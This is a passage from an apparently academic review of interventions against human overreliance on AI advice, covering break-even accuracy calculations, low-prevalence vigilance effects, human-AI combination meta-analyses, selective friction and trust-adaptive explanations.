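The intervention's effect is four times as large on wrong answers as on correct ones, but it still makes decisions worse when the AI is right more than 80% of the time.

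The same calculation gives a rough break-even accuracy for some of the experiments in earlier sections.

| Experiment | Change | $x$ | $y$ | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Delayed help instead of immediate help | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| Le and colleagues, house prices | Evidence on every price band instead of a recommendation | 20.6 | 6.6 | 76% |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation | 11.1 | 6.3 | 64% |
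| Si and colleagues, fact-checking | Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation | 21 | 14 | 60% |

These figures are uncertain, especially where $y$ is small, but all four interventions would probably reduce accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time. By contrast, adding sources to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers and slightly raised acceptance of correct ones in the experiment with the fictional model Theta. On those figures, it would help at any error rate.

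### Unequal costs, second guesses and time

The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do much more harm than one who doubts a correct diagnosis and orders another test. If accepting a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the left side of the condition becomes $k(1-p)x$. With the 20-point and 5-point effects and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the intervention reduces total harm if $k$ is above 4.75.

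Rejecting a wrong answer also does little good if the person then chooses another wrong one. If people find the right answer half the time after rejecting the AI's, the break-even accuracy in the example falls from 80% to 67%. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people who rejected the model's wrong suggestions were right only 29% of the time, which would lower break-even to 54%. Rejection is worth more if the person can ask an expert or postpone the decision.

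Finally, people pay for the extra time on every answer, right or wrong. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes per 100 answers. If it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points, that comes to five minutes for each wrong acceptance avoided when the AI is right half the time, and 50 minutes when it is right 95% of the time. The full condition is

$$k\,r\,(1-p)\,x > p\,y + t,$$

where $t$ is the cost of the extra time over 100 answers, in units of one wrongly rejected correct answer. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is ten times as costly as rejecting a correct one, $r$ is 50% and the AI is right 95% of the time. The left side is then 5 and $py$ is 4.75, which leaves very little to pay for the time spent on 100 decisions. Some designs take a lot of time, like the implied answers that Bo and colleagues tested, and people may abandon a tool whose extra steps they dislike.

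### Why experiments with frequent errors favour caution

The experiments on exam problems, hedges, house prices and teaching scenarios all used an AI that was wrong about half the time. At that error rate, if there are two possible answers and accepting a wrong one is as bad as rejecting a correct one, an intervention helps whenever it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of correct ones. Researchers have a practical reason to use such a high error rate, because a participant who judges 20 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time will see only one mistake on average. But a gain in accuracy at a 50% error rate is weak evidence of what would happen with a better AI.

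*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper on automated aids, cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70–75% of the time.

If a study reports acceptance of correct and wrong answers separately, readers can redo the calculation for a more accurate AI. This assumes that people would still accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates if errors were rarer. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

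The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it just had, its use would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They therefore responded to errors, but much less than the success rates would justify, and undervalued the most accurate tool by the most. (They had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so some may have expected more failures.)

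*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a paper on automated diagnosis, reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but that their reliance increases less than it should. Underreliance may therefore be the larger problem with a very accurate AI, and an intervention that encourages caution would make it worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams failed to adopt correct AI advice on 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped them. The AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started with the right answer.

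The best design may also depend on the AI's accuracy. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI and found that a devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. An "Analyzer", which supported the decision without directly recommending an answer, reduced both, but only when the AI performed badly.

Experiments differ from ordinary use in more than error rates. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that reliance research largely neglects to reproduce realistic decisions, and that getting people to engage with advice has a downside. Their review covered 56 studies, according to CHI 2026 map, a site that reviews papers from the conference where theirs appeared. The review doesn't show which way unrealistic tasks bias the results, so an effect measured in an online quiz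 could be larger or smaller at work.

### What rare errors do to vigilance

Looking for occasional mistakes in an AI's answers is similar to a radiologist's search for rare tumours. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes how people searching images miss about 10% of targets when targets are common, but 30–40% or more when they are rare. When targets are rare, people mostly keep their ability to tell them from other things ($d'$), but become less willing to report one. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same pattern in breast screening, where readers missed cancers at a prevalence of 1% that they found at 50%.

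If this carries over to AI advice, overreliance will rise as models improve, even if people stay just as good at spotting mistakes. Studies of automation give this some support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Some of this rise would be sensible, since a doubt about an answer is more likely to be a false alarm when nearly all answers are right. The rise becomes dangerous when a single wrong answer can do great harm.

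Feedback may make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became less willing to report rare targets mainly, or only, when they were told after each case whether they had been right. One of these experiments involved matching unfamiliar faces, as did the study by Kokje and colleagues. Feedback probably has this effect because it teaches people how rare the targets are. Jones and colleagues found that feedback taught students to resist an AI that was repeatedly wrong, but feedback about an AI that is nearly always right could teach people to stop checking.

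Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may still help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had people search mammograms for rare cancers with software that marked suspicious areas. People missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When the marks were optional, people seldom used them. The cancers were rare in this experiment, but the software's errors may not have been.

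Another intervention is planting known errors to keep people alert. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra cases that contained a target did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

### Why accepting every answer is a necessary baseline

An intervention can reduce overreliance and still leave people less accurate than the AI they are checking. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

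The differences here are in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was larger when AI alone did better than people alone ($g = -0.54$). When people alone did better than AI alone, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$).

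In one of the experiments, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than either alone at classifying birds. For the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For the birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

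Showing the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to these results. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The data also predate most experiments with language-model explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, argues that research of this kind neglects how people learn to work with an AI.

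Studies should therefore report how accurate people would have been if they had accepted every answer. This costs no effort, and when the AI is accurate it is hard to beat. In the signal-detection model used throughout, the acceptance threshold that gives the lowest total cost is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{k(1-p)}{p}.$$

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and a person has a $d'$ of 1, which is higher than most values in the experiments so far. To maximize accuracy, the person should accept nearly all correct answers and about 96% of wrong ones. They would then be right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted everything. With a $d'$ of 2, they should accept about 54% of wrong answers and would be right 93% of the time.

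A person who is poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones can therefore do best by overrelying very heavily. But if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the person with a $d'$ of 1 does best with a threshold that accepts only 31% of wrong answers and also rejects 31% of correct ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and in those cases a comparison with people working alone is also useful. Comparing with a baseline of accepting every AI recommendation still shows how much accuracy the human check adds or loses.

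### Intervening only on some answers

An intervention that does net harm on average may still help if it is applied only to doubtful answers. The previous section described a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated AI that gave 70 answers with 90% confidence and 30 with 40% confidence. Applying the 20-point and 5-point effects to each group gives the following results.

| Answers that trigger the step | Wrong answers no longer accepted | Correct answers newly rejected | Net gain |
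|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5.0 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| Only the 70 confident ones | 1.4 | 3.15 | −1.75 |
| Only the 30 unsure ones | 3.6 | 0.6 | +3.0 |

Using the step only when the model's uncertainty is high more than doubles the gain and saves 70% of the extra time. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes such a design, called selective friction. The person always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears when the model's uncertainty falls within a set range. The design relies on well-calibrated uncertainty and on people having learned what the flag means. It would still miss mistakes the model makes when its uncertainty is low.

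Identifying doubtful answers helps only if people can improve on them. When Xu and colleagues showed people two possible answers on low-confidence questions, accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. A good trigger would therefore also depend on what the person knows. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works on adaptive assistance and found that only ten modelled the person's uncertainty.

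High stakes make $k$ large, which can justify a step even when the AI is fairly reliable. But a system may be unable to determine the stakes. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller might come from a student revising for an exam or from a parent about to give the drug to a child.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A system could also step in when the user trusts it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

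Trust predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then assigned 30 laypeople or 20 doctors to each condition. One intervention added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5. Another added reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. At moments of low trust, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%. At moments of high trust, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. (The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentage points or relative changes.)

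Explanations worked less well when they appeared on every problem. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations did harm when trust in the AI was high and the AI was overconfident. A forced ten-second pause reduced laypeople's reliance errors when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The final experiment replaced the simulated AI with the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B and had 30 laypeople in each group. The figures again cover only problems on which the person initially disagreed with the AI.

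| User's trust | Measure | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but the comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment usually provides. The explanations may change people's trust, so the people who reach high trust in one group may differ from those who reach it in another. The analysis also pools decisions, which gives more weight to people whose trust was often extreme. When the researchers averaged over people instead, most comparisons at high or low trust had fewer than ten people per condition.

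The trigger also depended on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the interaction, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. None scored above 0.5 on the F1 measure for detecting high or low trust. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.)

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether trust was too high. A user who rates their trust in a highly accurate AI at 9 out of 10 may be right, and showing that user arguments against the AI's answers would mostly cast doubt on correct ones. A trigger for an intervention needs to detect that the AI is probably wrong, that the user is likely to accept its answer, and that the user could do better after a second look. Measuring trust helps only with the second, so it would work best combined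 with the model's confidence and the user's record on similar questions.

### Do the effects last?

No published experiment appears to have followed people for weeks to see whether an intervention against overreliance keeps working. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from tasks in which people make one decision at a time. Kim and colleagues' hedges, the two-sided explanations and the trust-adaptive prompts were also tested only briefly, so their effects had little time to wear off.

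Some effects may fade. In the study by Jain and colleagues, quotations helped people check sentences at first but not in a later round, when the pool of participants had more practice. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examined counter-explanations less closely when they appeared on every problem. If so, using an intervention sparingly might keep it effective for longer.

The closest long-term evidence is about exercise. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people who received personalised AI nudges for 28 days. Their performance held up throughout, but their improvement slowed, and they reported getting used to the nudges. Exercise is too different from checking answers for these results to predict how long a warning would work.

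Abstaining can also change how readily people accept the advice an AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people who considered themselves experts accepted less advice over time when the AI always gave it. Their acceptance did not decline when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had less advice to evaluate. People who rated their expertise low tended to accept less advice from an AI that sometimes abstained than from one that always gave advice. The results concern overall acceptance, so they don't show whether abstaining helped people tell good advice from bad.

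Long-term use could also reduce $r$, the chance that people find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports harm after brief use and calls for experiments over many sessions. If people become less able to answer alone, even an intervention that keeps them sceptical will prevent fewer mistakes.

A long experiment could also use a realistic error rate. Someone who asks an AI 20 questions a day will get about one wrong answer a day if the AI is right 95% of the time. Over five working weeks, researchers would have about 25 wrong answers per person, enough to compare overreliance in the early and late weeks.
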